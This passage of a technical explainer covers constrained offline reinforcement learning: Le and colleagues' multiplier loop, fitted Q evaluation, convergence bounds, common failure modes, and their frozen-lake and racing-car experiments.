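| 3 | 1.42 | fast | 16.67 | 4.00 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 1.70 | careful | 17.50 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.42 | fast | 16.00 | 4.40 | 1.06 |
| 21 | 1.42 | fast | 15.24 | 4.86 | 0.50 |

In round 1 the careful driver is 3 below the limit, so the multiplier's factor is e^{−0.3} = 0.74 and the slack's is 1. The new multiplier is 4 × 0.74/1.74 = 1.70. From round 2 on, λ alternates between 1.70 and 1.42, and the learned policy alternates with it. No single round produces an acceptable compromise, but the mixture approaches G = 5 and C = 15, the best possible result.

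In the long run the average multiplier is 1.56 instead of 5/3, so L_min approaches 10 + 3 × 1.56 = 14.68 and the gap approaches 0.32 rather than zero. With ω = 0.5 the loop stops at round 21, and with ω = 0.3 it never stops. Reducing η to 0.01 lowers the final gap to about 0.025. But the multiplier then moves so slowly that the first twelve rounds all produce the careful driver, and the loop needs nearly 120 rounds to bring the gap below 0.5.

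### The sign of the update

With the printed e^{−ηz}, the same example goes wrong in round 1. The careful driver is below the limit, yet the rule raises the multiplier from 2 to 2.30. The best response is the careful driver again, so the multiplier climbs towards 4 and the loop stays at C = 20, a third more than necessary.

That outcome is at least safe, but with B = 3, the multiplier starts at 1.5 and the first policy is the fast driver, whose braking cost of 8 exceeds the limit of 5. The printed rule then lowers the multiplier, so every later round also yields the fast driver. In both cases the gap grows instead of shrinking, so an implementation with this sign would never return a policy.

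The minus sign appears in the published paper, in the longer version with appendices, and in a variant of the algorithm in the appendix. It would be correct if z were τ − G, but both versions define z as G − τ. In the parent method, Agarwal and colleagues add η times the excess to the logarithm of each weight, so the sign is plus. Le and colleagues' convergence proof also needs a multiplier player who maximises L. In their racing experiment, the mixture exceeded the braking limit in the first few rounds and then met it, which the printed rule would tend to prevent. So the error is probably only in the text. Le and colleagues link a GitHub implementation from their project page, and Le's doctoral thesis, *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (2020), presents the method again. This line is worth checking in either one before running anything built on it.

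### Why the loop converges

The proof depends on the multiplier player's regret. After T rounds, regret R_T is the difference between the total L that the best fixed multipliers would have earned against π₁, …, π_T and the total that the actual λ₁, …, λ_T earned. An online algorithm has no regret, in the technical sense, if R_T grows more slowly than T. Le and colleagues' argument for the general loop then takes four lines:

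max over λ of L(π̂_T, λ) = max over λ of (1/T) Σ L(π_t, λ)

≤ (1/T) Σ L(π_t, λ_t) + R_T/T

≤ (1/T) Σ L(π, λ_t) + R_T/T, for any policy π

= L(π, λ̂_T) + R_T/T

The first and last lines use linearity. The second uses the definition of regret, and the third holds because π_t is the best response to λ_t, so no other policy has a lower L in that round. Choosing the π that minimises the last line shows that the gap is at most R_T/T. If regret grows like √T, the gap falls like 1/√T, and reaching a gap of ω takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ω².

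Exponentiated gradient has regret of this order, by a standard argument. Give each of the m + 1 coordinates a weight of 1 and multiply it by e^{ηz_t[i]} in every round, so that λ_t[i] is B times coordinate i's share of the total weight. After T rounds the total is at least as large as any single weight, e^{ηΣz_t[i]}. In each round, the total grows by a factor of at most exp(ηλ_tᵀz_t/B + η²Ḡ²), where Ḡ is the largest possible size of any entry of z and ηḠ is at most 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by B/η gives, for every coordinate i,

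B Σ z_t[i] − Σ λ_tᵀz_t ≤ B log(m + 1)/η + ηBḠ²T

The left side is the regret against putting the whole budget on coordinate i. Any other fixed choice of multipliers is an average of such choices. With the minus sign, the same steps would bound the regret of a player who minimises L, and the second line of the convergence proof would fail.

Theorem 4.1 states the result for the main algorithm:

L̂_max − L̂_min ≤ 2B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²

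The first term falls with the number of rounds. The second is the price of a coarse step, and only a smaller η reduces it, as in the worked example. Setting η = ω/(4Ḡ²B) makes each term at most ω/2 after

T = 16B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω²

rounds. For B = 10, Ḡ = 1, m = 2 and ω = 0.1, this is about 176,000 rounds, or 352,000 FQI runs and more than a million evaluations. Nobody would train neural networks that many times.

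Part of that number comes from the proof by Le and colleagues, which compares both L̂_max and L̂_min with L̂(π̂_T, λ̂_T) and counts the regret each time. The four-line argument counts the regret once, and with η = ω/(2Ḡ²B) it needs only 4B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω² rounds, about 44,000. *FIFA* (2022), which applies the loop to fair classification with imbalanced data, gives a bound of the same form.

The number of rounds can also be much larger depending on what Ḡ stands for. The problem statement defines Ḡ as the largest constraint cost of a single step, but z contains discounted totals, which can reach 20 for a braking indicator with γ = 0.95. Raising Ḡ from 1 to 20 multiplies the number of rounds by 400, to about 70 million under Theorem 4.1.

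These are worst-case numbers, and the loop can stop much sooner. For the two drivers with ω = 0.5 and Ḡ = 8, the theorem's bound is about 45,000 rounds, but the loop stopped after 21. The gap also fell quickly in the frozen-lake experiment. The theorem is useful in practice for showing how the number of rounds scales. The bound grows with the square of B and of 1/ω, but only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so going from two constraints to 20 multiplies it by less than three.

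### When the learner is only approximate

The convergence proof assumes that the best response is exact. If each π_t is only within ε of the best response, the third line and the bound on the gap each gain an ε. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the loop to classifiers with more than two classes and proves convergence with such approximate responses.

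In the batch setting, ε is hard to know. FQI chooses its policy with one set of regressions and FQE evaluates it with another, so the policy is not guaranteed to minimise FQE's estimate of the Lagrangian, although the proof of Theorem 4.1 assumes that it does.

A poor response in the gap test can make the loop stop too early. In the long run of the worked example, the average multiplier is 1.56 and the true best response to it is the fast driver, so L_min is 14.68. If FQI mistakenly returns the careful driver, the computed L̂_min is 20 − 3 × 1.56 = 15.32. This is above L_max, so the gap is −0.32 and the test passes at any tolerance. The gap can't be negative when the values are exact, so a negative gap is a reason to check the learner.

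### Choosing the bound B

Le and colleagues point out that solving the constrained problem exactly would require B to be infinite. With a finite B, the penalty for exceeding a limit is at most B per unit, so a policy that exceeds the limit may lower the objective by more than the penalty adds.

With B = 1.5, the multiplier for the two drivers cannot reach 5/3. Every round produces the fast driver, λ rises towards 1.5, and L_max and L_min both approach 14.5. The gap between them closes, so the test passes and the loop returns a policy with G = 8, above the limit of 5. A small gap alone therefore does not show that the policy meets the limits.

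How large must B be? Let π_s be a policy that is below every limit by at least a margin s, as Slater's condition requires. At the optimal multipliers λ*, the minimum of L over all policies is C*, so L(π_s, λ*) is at least C*. Rearranging gives

Σ λᵢ* ≤ (C(π_s) − C*)/s

For the careful driver, this bound is (20 − 15)/3 = 5/3, which happens to be exact. In practice C* is unknown, but we can replace it with the lowest cost without any limits, which only makes the bound larger. Here the bound becomes (20 − 10)/3 ≈ 3.3, so B = 4 is enough.

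Raising a borderline threshold only slightly to meet Slater's condition can make the formula's bound on the multipliers very large. With a margin of 0.01 and costs that differ by 10, the formula allows multipliers of up to 1,000. The theorem then requires 10,000 times as many rounds as with B = 10.

Once the loop has stopped, Le and colleagues bound the mixture's estimated excess over any limit by 2(C̄ + ω)/B, where C̄ is the largest possible main cost. For the two drivers with C̄ = 20 and ω = 0.5, that is about 10, although neither driver can exceed the limit by more than 3. When B is larger than Σλᵢ*, the same definitions give a much tighter bound. Let v be the mixture's largest excess. L_max is at least C(π̂) + Bv, L_min is at most C*, and C(π̂) can be below C* by at most v Σλᵢ*. The gap is therefore at least (B − Σλᵢ*)v, and so

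v ≤ ω/(B − Σλᵢ*)

This is 0.5/(4 − 1.67), or about 0.2, for the two drivers. Both bounds apply only to the estimated costs. Theorem 4.4 adds the errors of FQI and FQE.

If no mixture can meet the limits, a larger B doesn't help. Take the earlier pair of drivers with braking and lane costs of (5, 30) and (15, 10), limits of 8 and 15, and equal main costs. The loop approaches the mixture that uses the first driver on 40 per cent of drives. Its costs are 11 and 18, so it exceeds both limits by 3. The gap still closes, so a user should always compare Ĝ(π̂) with τ directly. If the multipliers have used up the whole budget B, that is a sign that B is too small or the limits are incompatible.

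### A variant with linear value functions

For problems with a good set of features, Le and colleagues also give a cheaper version. It describes each state and action by k features φ(x, a) and represents Q as a weighted sum wᵀφ(x, a). The learner is least-squares policy iteration. For a given policy π, it goes through the record once to build

A = Σ φ(x, a)(φ(x, a) − γφ(x′, π(x′)))ᵀ and b = Σ φ(x, a)c

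and solves Aw = b. It then switches to the policy that takes the action with the lowest wᵀφ in each state, and repeats until w stops changing. Constraint costs come from the same equations with g in place of c. Each step solves k linear equations, which is far cheaper than training a network.

Online gradient descent replaces exponentiated gradient. It adds η(Ĝ(π_t) − τ) to the multipliers and scales them back if their Euclidean length exceeds B. It needs no slack coordinate. The regret grows like √(mT) instead of √(T log m), which makes little difference for two constraints but a lot for hundreds. The printed update again has a minus sign where it should have a plus, and the printed projection allows negative multipliers. Even with the correct sign, if the policy stayed well under the braking limit, that limit's multiplier would eventually become negative and reward the learner for braking.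 An implementation therefore also has to clip the multipliers at zero.

A more serious problem is that the variant returns the single policy that is greedy for the average of the weight vectors w_t, but reports the average of the individual policies' costs as that policy's costs. This average is correct for a mixture of the policies, but generally wrong for the single policy. Suppose the only decision is which of the two drivers to use for a whole drive, with one feature per driver. The weights in round t are then 10 + 8λ_t for the fast driver and 20 + 2λ_t for the careful one. With η = 0.1, gradient descent eventually alternates between λ = 1.5 and λ = 1.8, which average 1.65. The averaged weights are 23.2 and 23.3, so the returned policy always uses the fast driver. Its true braking cost is 8, but the algorithm reports 5.

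### Running one policy instead of the mixture

A mixture is inconvenient to deploy. *FIFA* notes that exponentiated gradient has to store every intermediate model, which is less feasible for large networks. In that case, it reports, practitioners prefer a grid search over multipliers because it yields one deterministic model. A random draw may also be hard to justify to a passenger or a regulator.

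Taking the policy from the last round is the worst shortcut. In the worked example, the last policy when the loop stopped at round 21 was the fast driver, which exceeds the limit by 3. Le and colleagues instead suggest using the FQE estimates the loop has already computed to choose the best individual policy. Among the policies that meet the limit, this selects the careful driver, whose main cost is 20, compared with 15.24 for the mixture.

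With several limits, the mixture may contain no single policy that meets them all. Suppose both limits are 10 and the mixture gives equal weight to two policies with constraint costs of (4, 14) and (14, 4). The mixture meets both limits, with average costs of 9, but each policy breaks one. In Le and colleagues' racing experiment, however, the individual policies almost always satisfied the constraints and tended to have a lower main cost than the behaviour policy. How much worse a single policy does than the mixture depends on whether the learner happened to produce one near the best compromise.

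There is also a middle course, which is to keep the mixture but make it small. The loop has stored Ĉ(π_t) and Ĝ(π_t) for every round, so a linear program can choose new weights α_t ≥ 0 that sum to 1:

minimise Σ α_t Ĉ(π_t) subject to Σ α_t Ĝ(π_t) ≤ τ

If any weighting meets the limits, this program has a best solution that uses at most m + 1 policies. So with two constraints, at most three networks need to be stored, however many rounds the loop ran. For the 21 rounds of the worked example, the program puts half the weight on each driver and lowers the main cost from 15.24 to 15.

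Both the linear program and the choice of a single policy favour policies with low estimated costs, and some of those estimates will be low by chance. If 100 policies all have a true braking cost of 5.2 and the estimates vary by a few tenths, many will appear to meet a limit of 5. The selected policy therefore needs a new cost estimate from data the loop has not used.

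## Estimating one policy's constraint cost with fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which Le and colleagues introduced together with their multiplier loop, estimates a policy's constraint cost from recorded steps alone. It requires what the target policy would do in each recorded state, but not the probabilities with which the old driver chose actions.

### The algorithm step by step

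To estimate one constraint cost of a policy π, with per-step cost g:

1. Choose a starting function Q₀, for instance zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step i, compute the action π(x′ᵢ) that the target policy would take in the next state, and form the target yᵢ = gᵢ + γ Q₀(x′ᵢ, π(x′ᵢ)).
3. Fit a function Q₁(xᵢ, aᵢ) to these targets by least squares.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with Q₁ in place of Q₀, and so on for K rounds.
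5. Average Q_K(x₀, π(x₀)) over the starting states. This is the estimate Ĝ(π).

Steps 2 and 3 involve two drivers. The old driver chose the action aᵢ, which only determines where the regression fits the target. The target assumes that the new driver acts from the next state on. Apart from the choice of cost, the targets differ from FQI's only in using γ Q(x′, π(x′)) instead of γ minₐ Q(x′, a).

Each constraint has its own g, so it needs its own run. The next states and the target policy's actions are the same in every run, so a program can compute them once. If the policy picks actions at random, the regression target uses the average of Q over those actions. *DT²* (2026), which uses FQE to rank policies while training simulators, approximates this average with 32 sampled actions.

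The target for an episode's last step depends on why the episode ended. If a fall into a hole ended it, the target is g alone, since no further cost can follow. If the recording stopped at a time limit, the car would have driven on, so the target still needs its second term.

### A two-state example

Suppose a car is either at the centre of the lane or at its edge, and each step at the edge costs 1. Under the new policy, the car drifts from the centre to the edge with probability 0.1 per step and returns from the edge with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the true costs from the two states satisfy

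V(centre) = 0.9 × [0.9 V(centre) + 0.1 V(edge)]

V(edge) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(centre) + 0.5 V(edge)]

The solution is about 1.41 from the centre and 2.97 from the edge. FQE approaches these values round by round. In a problem this small, the function can be a table with one entry per state, and the regression averages the targets for each entry. In round 1 every target is the step's own cost, so the entries are 0 for the centre and 1 for the edge. A tenth of the steps from the centre end at the edge, which now has the value 1, so in round 2 the centre's entry becomes 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09.

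| Round | Centre, starting from 0 | Edge, starting from 0 | Centre, starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 1.45 | 8.19 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.69 | 7.49 |
| 13 | 0.98 | 2.55 | 3.52 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 2.59 | 3.31 |
| 30 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 1.76 |
| 60 | 1.40 | 2.97 | 1.42 |

If the car starts at the centre and the threshold is 1, the policy exceeds the limit by 41 per cent. But if the evaluation starts from a table of zeros and stops at or before round 13, its estimate will fall within the limit, because after K rounds the table includes the cost of only the first K steps.

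The table in the example uses exact probabilities, but a record supplies only observed frequencies, and more rounds of FQE do not correct the sampling error. If 100 recorded steps from the centre included six drifts instead of the expected ten, FQE would converge to 0.89 and the policy would pass. Six or fewer drifts occur in about 12 per cent of such records.

### How many rounds, and from what start

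As with exact Bellman updates, K should be large enough to make γ^K small. Reducing γ^K to 1 per cent takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 458 at γ = 0.99. The error theorem of Le and colleagues contains γ^(K/2) instead, which takes twice as many rounds to reach 1 per cent.

Their algorithm starts from a random function. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) starts from zero. Zero is the riskier choice when the cost has an upper limit, because the estimate rises towards the true cost from below. It is better to start from the largest possible total, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a cost of at most 1 per step, or 10 in the example. Stopping early then risks wrongly rejecting a policy rather than wrongly approving one.

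Running FQE from both a low and a high initial estimate is a useful check. In the example, the two estimates differ by exactly 10 × 0.9^K after K rounds, and the true value lies between them. At round 13 they are 0.98 and 3.52, so the run is clearly too short. With a neural network, regression errors can move the estimates so that the true value no longer lies between them, but a remaining gap is still a clear reason to continue.

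Some users shorten the horizon on purpose. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used FQE to decide when to stop training a policy, and found that the choice was best at an intermediate evaluation horizon of 20 steps. A shorter horizon can work for ranking policies, because an underestimate common to all of them does not change their order. It is not suitable for checking policies against a constraint threshold, since the same underestimate can let them all pass.

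### Actions missing from the record

FQE evaluates Q at the action the target policy takes in the next state, but the recorded data may not include that action in that state. A policy learned by FQI may even favour such actions, because FQI tends to select actions whose costs it underestimates.

Suppose that in the two-state example the new driver steers back hard from the edge, while the old driver only steered back gently. A table then never updates its entry for hard steering at the edge. If the table's entries start at 0, the estimate for the centre stays at 0, and if they start at 10, it settles at 4.74. The gap between the two runs stops shrinking, whereas it would still be shrinking if the only problem were too few rounds, so a user can tell the two problems apart.

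A network hides the gap because it extrapolates a value for hard steering from gentle steering, and both runs may agree on that value although nothing in the record supports it. So it is better to check the actions directly, by fitting a model of the old driver's behaviour and finding how often it gives π(x′) a negligible probability. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) fits such a model to clinicians' recorded treatments. At its independent test site, it also constrains the target policy to overlap with what clinicians there did, and uses the constrained probabilities in FQE. The estimate is then for the constrained policy, so a hospital relying on it would have to deploy that policy and not the original.

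### Function classes that cannot hold the answer

The regression can only return functions its model can represent. In an extreme case, the model has a single number v for both states of the example. Suppose 5 per cent of the recorded steps are at the edge. Each round sets v to the average target, and the rounds converge to the solution of v = 0.05 + 0.9v, which is 0.5. This estimate is well under the threshold of 1, and the rounds show all the usual signs of convergence. If a sixth of the recorded steps had been at the edge, as in the new driver's own long-run driving, the estimate would have been 1.67. The estimate depends on where the old driver spent time, which should have no bearing on the new driver's cost.

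Splitting the errors by state makes the fault easy to see. The targets average 0.95 more than v at the edge and 0.05 less at the centre. These errors cancel to zero over the whole record, so the overall average does not reveal the fault.

A larger function class may not reduce this error, although Le and colleagues expect a sufficiently expressive one to make it small. FQE needs a class that does more than represent the true Q function. Standard analyses require Bellman completeness, which means that applying the Bellman evaluation operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out that enlarging the class can move it further from completeness, because it must then also represent the targets that the added functions produce.

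Models can also be too flexible. In tests on eight environments, Voloshin and colleagues found that regression-based estimators did worse with too little representational power and also with too much, which led to overfitting. Within one round, choosing the right amount is an ordinary supervised learning problem. The targets are fixed, so squared error on held-out steps is a fair way to choose the network's size or when to stop training. This error can't be used to compare finished Q functions fairly, because each has its own targets.

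### Divergence

The rounds can also fail to converge at all, even when the model contains the right answer. Consider a car that is at either low or high speed. Under the new policy it speeds up at once, stays fast and never brakes, so its true braking cost is zero from both speeds. The model has one weight w and predicts a cost of w at low speed and 2w at high speed, which is exactly right for w = 0. If the record is split evenly between the two speeds and γ = 0.9, a round of least squares changes the weight to

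w′ = 0.9 × 2w × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 1.08 w

Any error in w therefore grows by 8 per cent per round, or about 2,200-fold in 100 rounds. If w starts at 0.01, the estimate diverges to infinity and the policy fails its check, but if it starts at −0.01, the estimate diverges to minus infinity and the policy passes any limit.

van der Laan and Kallus trace this to a mismatch between two averages. The regression keeps errors small on average over the record. The Bellman operator shrinks errors on average over the states and actions that the target policy visits. When the two mixes differ, the combined step need not shrink anything. Their fix leaves the targets alone and weights each recorded step by the ratio of the target policy's occupancy to the recorded one. In the example, the new policy spends about 5 per cent of its discounted time at low speed, so slow steps get a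 weight of 0.1 and fast steps 1.9. The factor of 1.08 drops to 0.91, and w goes to zero.

In their main test, a pole-balancing task with γ = 0.98, they estimated the weights from data and compared weighted with ordinary FQE on 50 datasets of 25,000 steps each. The weighted version was better on 44 of the 50, but the mean absolute error fell by only 14.2 per cent, from 6.000 to 5.148. The weights are estimated without using the costs, so one set can be used in the runs for all the constraints. But the weights can't make up for steps missing from the recorded data, and the convergence proof covers convex function classes, which ordinary neural networks don't form.

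Most neural versions of FQE do not solve the regression fully in each round. Instead, they take some gradient steps towards targets computed with a frozen copy of the network, called a target network, and then refresh the copy. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which such schemes converge for models that are linear in their features. Taking one step per refresh, taking several steps and solving the full regression all solve the same linear system in different ways, and convergence of one does not imply convergence of another. If some features are redundant, taking more steps per refresh without lowering the learning rate can cause divergence.

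So adjusting the refresh rate is worth trying when a run diverges, but it may not work. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that target networks make the updates steadier without changing where they end up, and that they do not fix a projected update that fails to contract. In the single-weight example, taking fewer gradient steps per round only slows the growth of w.

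Divergence also depends on the policy under evaluation. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in preliminary work, FQE often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning, a common offline method. The simplest way to detect divergence is to check whether estimates fall outside the range of possible values. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) excludes any policy whose estimated value exceeds the largest possible value by more than 100. For a constraint cost between 0 and 1 per step, every correct value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Estimates below this range matter more than estimates above it, because a negative estimate makes a policy look safe. Clipping the targets to this range keeps the estimates from blowing up but also hides the divergence, so the program should count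 how often it clips.

### Settings for neural networks

Recent papers stabilise FQE in quite different ways. *DT²* trains a separate network for each policy. It limits the size of each gradient and uses layer normalisation to keep the signals inside the network on a steady scale. It refreshes the target network every five passes through the data. It also standardises the per-step rewards to mean 0 and variance 1, then converts the predictions back to the original scale.

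Subtracting the mean from constraint costs is risky. If the car brakes on 10 per cent of recorded steps and γ = 0.99, the subtraction removes 10 from the discounted total of an endless drive, and the conversion has to add it back. The subtraction removes less than 10 from an episode that ends early, so adding 10 back overstates the cost. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this.

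*Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) compresses large targets with a logarithm-like function called symlog, so that its networks can reach large values quickly. This too needs care with rare costs. If a target is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, its mean is 1, but a least-squares fit on the compressed scale, converted back, gives about 0.27. Many constraints concern rare, high-cost events, and underestimating their cost can make a policy seem to satisfy a constraint that it violates.

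Choosing such settings from recorded data alone is still hard. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, study a related estimator that mixes one-step and two-step Bellman errors. They note that the best mix depends on the dynamics, the function class and the data, and call finding it from offline data a challenge shared by many off-policy evaluation methods. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* fixed FQE's network in advance (two layers and a hidden size of 256 for classic control tasks) because it was unclear how to select one. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found FQE fairly robust to the number of training steps but called the choice of its other settings an open problem.

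*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that tuning is circular, because people use FQE to tune the learner but then have to tune FQE too. In *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, Miyaguchi (2022) derives four methods for selecting FQE's hyperparameters, which differ in running time and in how much distribution shift they tolerate.

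### Why held-out Bellman error misleads

The natural way to choose between two finished Q functions is to see which comes closer to satisfying the Bellman equation on held-out steps. The Bellman error is Q(x, a) − (T^π Q)(x, a), and it is zero everywhere for the true function. But T^π Q is an average over next states, while each recorded step has only one next state. Squaring the difference between Q and a single target therefore measures, on average,

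(Bellman error)² + γ² × variance of Q(x′, π(x′))

The second term is larger for a function that assigns different values to the possible next states. In the two-state example, with 5 per cent of the record at the edge, the true function has a held-out squared error of 0.19, all of it from the variance term. The model with a single number has no variance term, and its error is 0.05. Choosing by held-out error would therefore select the wrong function, whose estimate of 0.5 passes a failing policy. A second, independent next state for each recorded step would solve this problem, but a log of real driving never contains one.

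Liu and colleagues avoid the square. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, gives each candidate Qᵢ the score

max over k of | average of Qₖ(x, a) × (Qᵢ(x, a) − g − γ Qᵢ(x′, π(x′))) |

where k runs over all the candidates, and it picks the lowest score. The randomness of the next state now averages out instead of adding up. With enough data the true function in the example scores 0 and the single-number model 0.074, so the right one wins.

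The researchers tested LSTD-Tournament on a simulated one-legged robot, using 3,200 recorded steps and 15 candidate simulators that differed in gravity or noise. It was reliable throughout, while some rivals were occasionally better but failed badly when the true environment changed. To their surprise, it also generally beat more complicated methods that had direct access to the simulators. However, the test covered only one environment, and the guarantee assumes that the correct Q function is among the candidates. The tournament would still select a candidate if every candidate network had too few units or extrapolated wrongly to hard steering.

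A low Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values, even when the error is computed exactly. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) compared three evaluation methods on a million steps recorded under the target policy itself, the easiest possible case. The method that minimised Bellman error directly had the lowest Bellman error, followed by FQE, but the ranking by accuracy of the values was different, and FQE estimated the values well in these experiments. Bellman error can mislead because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. Also, if relevant steps are missing, a function can satisfy the equation on the whole record and still be far from the true values.

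### Calibration and ensembles

A less demanding test groups states by their predicted cost and checks whether the average target in each group matches the prediction. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) call a function that passes this test Bellman calibrated. They also give a way to correct the predictions, which repeats the Bellman update on the groups and replaces each predicted value with a corrected one. If FQE stops at round 3 of the two-state example, its predictions of 0.20 and 1.69 are far too low, but they differ between the two states, so recalibration can raise them to 1.41 and 2.97 without retraining the original model.

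Calibration cannot restore a distinction that the model never made. The single-number model puts both states in one group, where their errors cancel, so it counts as perfectly calibrated at 0.5. Calibration is therefore good at catching estimates on the wrong scale, such as those from early stopping, but it doesn't help when a model ignores the edge of the lane.

An ensemble, which repeats FQE with different random initial weights, is the easiest further check. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* trains three networks per policy and averages their predictions. The average is steadier than any single run, but the spread is at least as informative when checking a limit. If three runs give braking costs of 8, 9 and 13 against a threshold of 10, their average is exactly 10, but nobody should approve a policy on that basis.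 Wide disagreement often comes from actions missing from the record, where the networks extrapolate differently. Close agreement is weaker evidence because the networks share one record and one architecture; any number of single-number models, for instance, would agree on 0.5. For the spread to include the effect of which data happened to be recorded, each network has to train on a resampled version of the record.

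## Two full runs: a frozen lake and a racing car

In 2019, Le and colleagues tried out the whole loop on two simulated problems. Because both problems were simulated, they could also run the policies afterwards and measure their true costs. These were the settings:

| | Frozen lake | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| State | Cell of an 8 × 8 grid | Three stacked colour images, 96 × 96 pixels each |
| Actions | 4 directions | 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake |
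| Record | 5,000 episodes | About 94,000 transitions |
| Main cost | −1 for reaching the goal | 0.1 per time step, −3.56 per new piece of track |
| Constraint costs | 1 for stepping into a hole | 1 per braking action; distance from the lane centre |
| Thresholds | 0.1 | About 75 per cent of an online agent's costs |
| Bound B | 30 | 10 |
| Learning rate η | 50 | 0.01 |

In the racing case, FQI and FQE both used convolutional networks, the standard type for images. The description of the experiments omits the discount factor, the number of regression passes, the stopping tolerance ω and the layout of the networks. Anyone repeating the runs would have to look for these in the code linked from the project page.

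### The frozen lake

The agent starts from a fixed cell and has to reach a goal cell. The episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls. If it tries to move off the edge, it stays where it was. Le and colleagues report that the duality gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. In test runs, the policy always met the limit on falls, and its main cost converged to that of a Q-learning agent trained online without any limit.

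The frozen lake run shows that the loop works from end to end, but it hardly tests the constraint, because reaching the goal and avoiding holes do not conflict. An agent that falls into a hole has also failed to reach the goal, so minimising the main cost already discourages falling into holes. If the ice is not slippery, the best route never ends in a hole, and the right multiplier is zero.

These settings bring the multiplier close to zero almost at once. With B = 30, the multiplier and the slack both start at 15. If the first policy never falls, it is 0.1 below the limit, and with η = 50 the multiplier's factor is e^{−5}, or 0.007. The multiplier then drops to 0.2 in the second round and 0.001 in the third. If the later policies are equally good, the gap after t rounds is about 1.5/t, which fits the quick and steady decline in the experiment. With the minus sign printed in the update rule,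 the gap would have risen from 1.5 towards 3, so the decline is further evidence that the code had the correct sign.

Le and colleagues take the decline as support for their theory, but we can conclude very little from Theorem 4.1 at these settings. With η = 50, its bound on the gap is above 3,000, while the gap in this problem can't exceed about 30.

It is also unclear how the data was collected. The main text describes the behaviour policy as the shortest path to the goal with random errors added, but the appendix describes an agent that chose 95 per cent of its actions at random and took the other 5 per cent from a trained network. The first policy would mostly cover a corridor along the shortest path, while the second would cover nearly every action in every cell it visited, which makes learning much easier.

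The threshold suggests that the main text, not the appendix, is right, because it implies that the behaviour policy's constraint cost was about 0.13. Every episode ends at the goal or in a hole, so without discounting the behaviour policy must have reached the goal about 87 per cent of the time. An agent that moves almost at random among holes would be unlikely to do that. Strong discounting or a time limit on episodes could also explain the low cost.

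### The racing car

The racing game divides its track into 281 tiles. A car earns 1,000/281, or about 3.56, for each new tile and loses 0.1 for each time step, so one new tile offsets the penalty for about 36 steps. The task is to cover more than 95 per cent of the tiles within 1,000 steps.

Le and colleagues first trained a DDQN agent, a Q-learning network that learns by driving in the simulator, on this main cost alone. They then recorded randomised runs of the agent. Each recorded state consists of the current image and the images from three and six frames earlier, and each action lasts three frames. Each action combines steering (left, right or straight), gas (on or off) and brake (off or 0.2).

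Half of the 12 actions include braking, so an agent that picks actions at random brakes half the time. Some of the braking in the record therefore comes from the randomisation, and a learner can improve on the record just by leaving out the random actions. Meeting the thresholds is harder, because they come from the online agent's costs without the randomisation.

In the first several rounds, the mixture exceeded the braking limit. After that it met both limits, and its main cost was comparable to the online agent's, which had trained without limits. It also clearly improved on the behaviour policy in the main cost and both constraint costs. Le and colleagues give these results as curves without a table, so the size of the margins is hard to judge.

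This is a much better test than the frozen lake, because fast driving does conflict with the two limits. But the record came from the same agent that set the standard for the main cost, so it already contained good driving. The experiment therefore shows that the loop can make a good driver smoother without much loss of speed, but not that it can produce a good driver from a record of mediocre driving.

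The multipliers probably did not move far in the early rounds. With B = 10 and two constraints, each starts at 3.33. If the braking cost had been 5 above its limit in each of the first five rounds, and the lane cost exactly at its limit, then with η = 0.01 the braking multiplier would have risen only to 3.91. Unless the excess was much larger, either a small change in the multiplier was enough to change the driving, or the policies differed for unrelated reasons, such as the networks' random initial weights. Repeating the whole run several times would help to separate these explanations, but Le and colleagues mention repeated trials only for their comparison of estimators.

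Almost all of the individual policies in the mixture met the limits on their own, although their costs varied. The mixture therefore did not depend on policies well below the limits to offset others far above them.

### Fixed penalties on the same record

Le and colleagues compared the loop with learning once at fixed penalties. They first ran regularised least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), which uses linear value functions, with the multipliers that the loop had found and features from one of their best FQI networks. LSPI achieved a good main cost but did not stay acceptably within the limits.

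In that comparison, the loop used FQI and the baseline used LSPI, so the failure could be due to the linear learner rather than the fixed penalties. A grid search over penalties for both learners is more informative. About 10 per cent of the regularised policies met both limits, but none of the LSPI policies did. It is unclear whether the 10 per cent refers to the FQI policies alone or to both learners together. If it covers both, and the two grids were the same size, about 20 per cent of the FQI policies met both limits.

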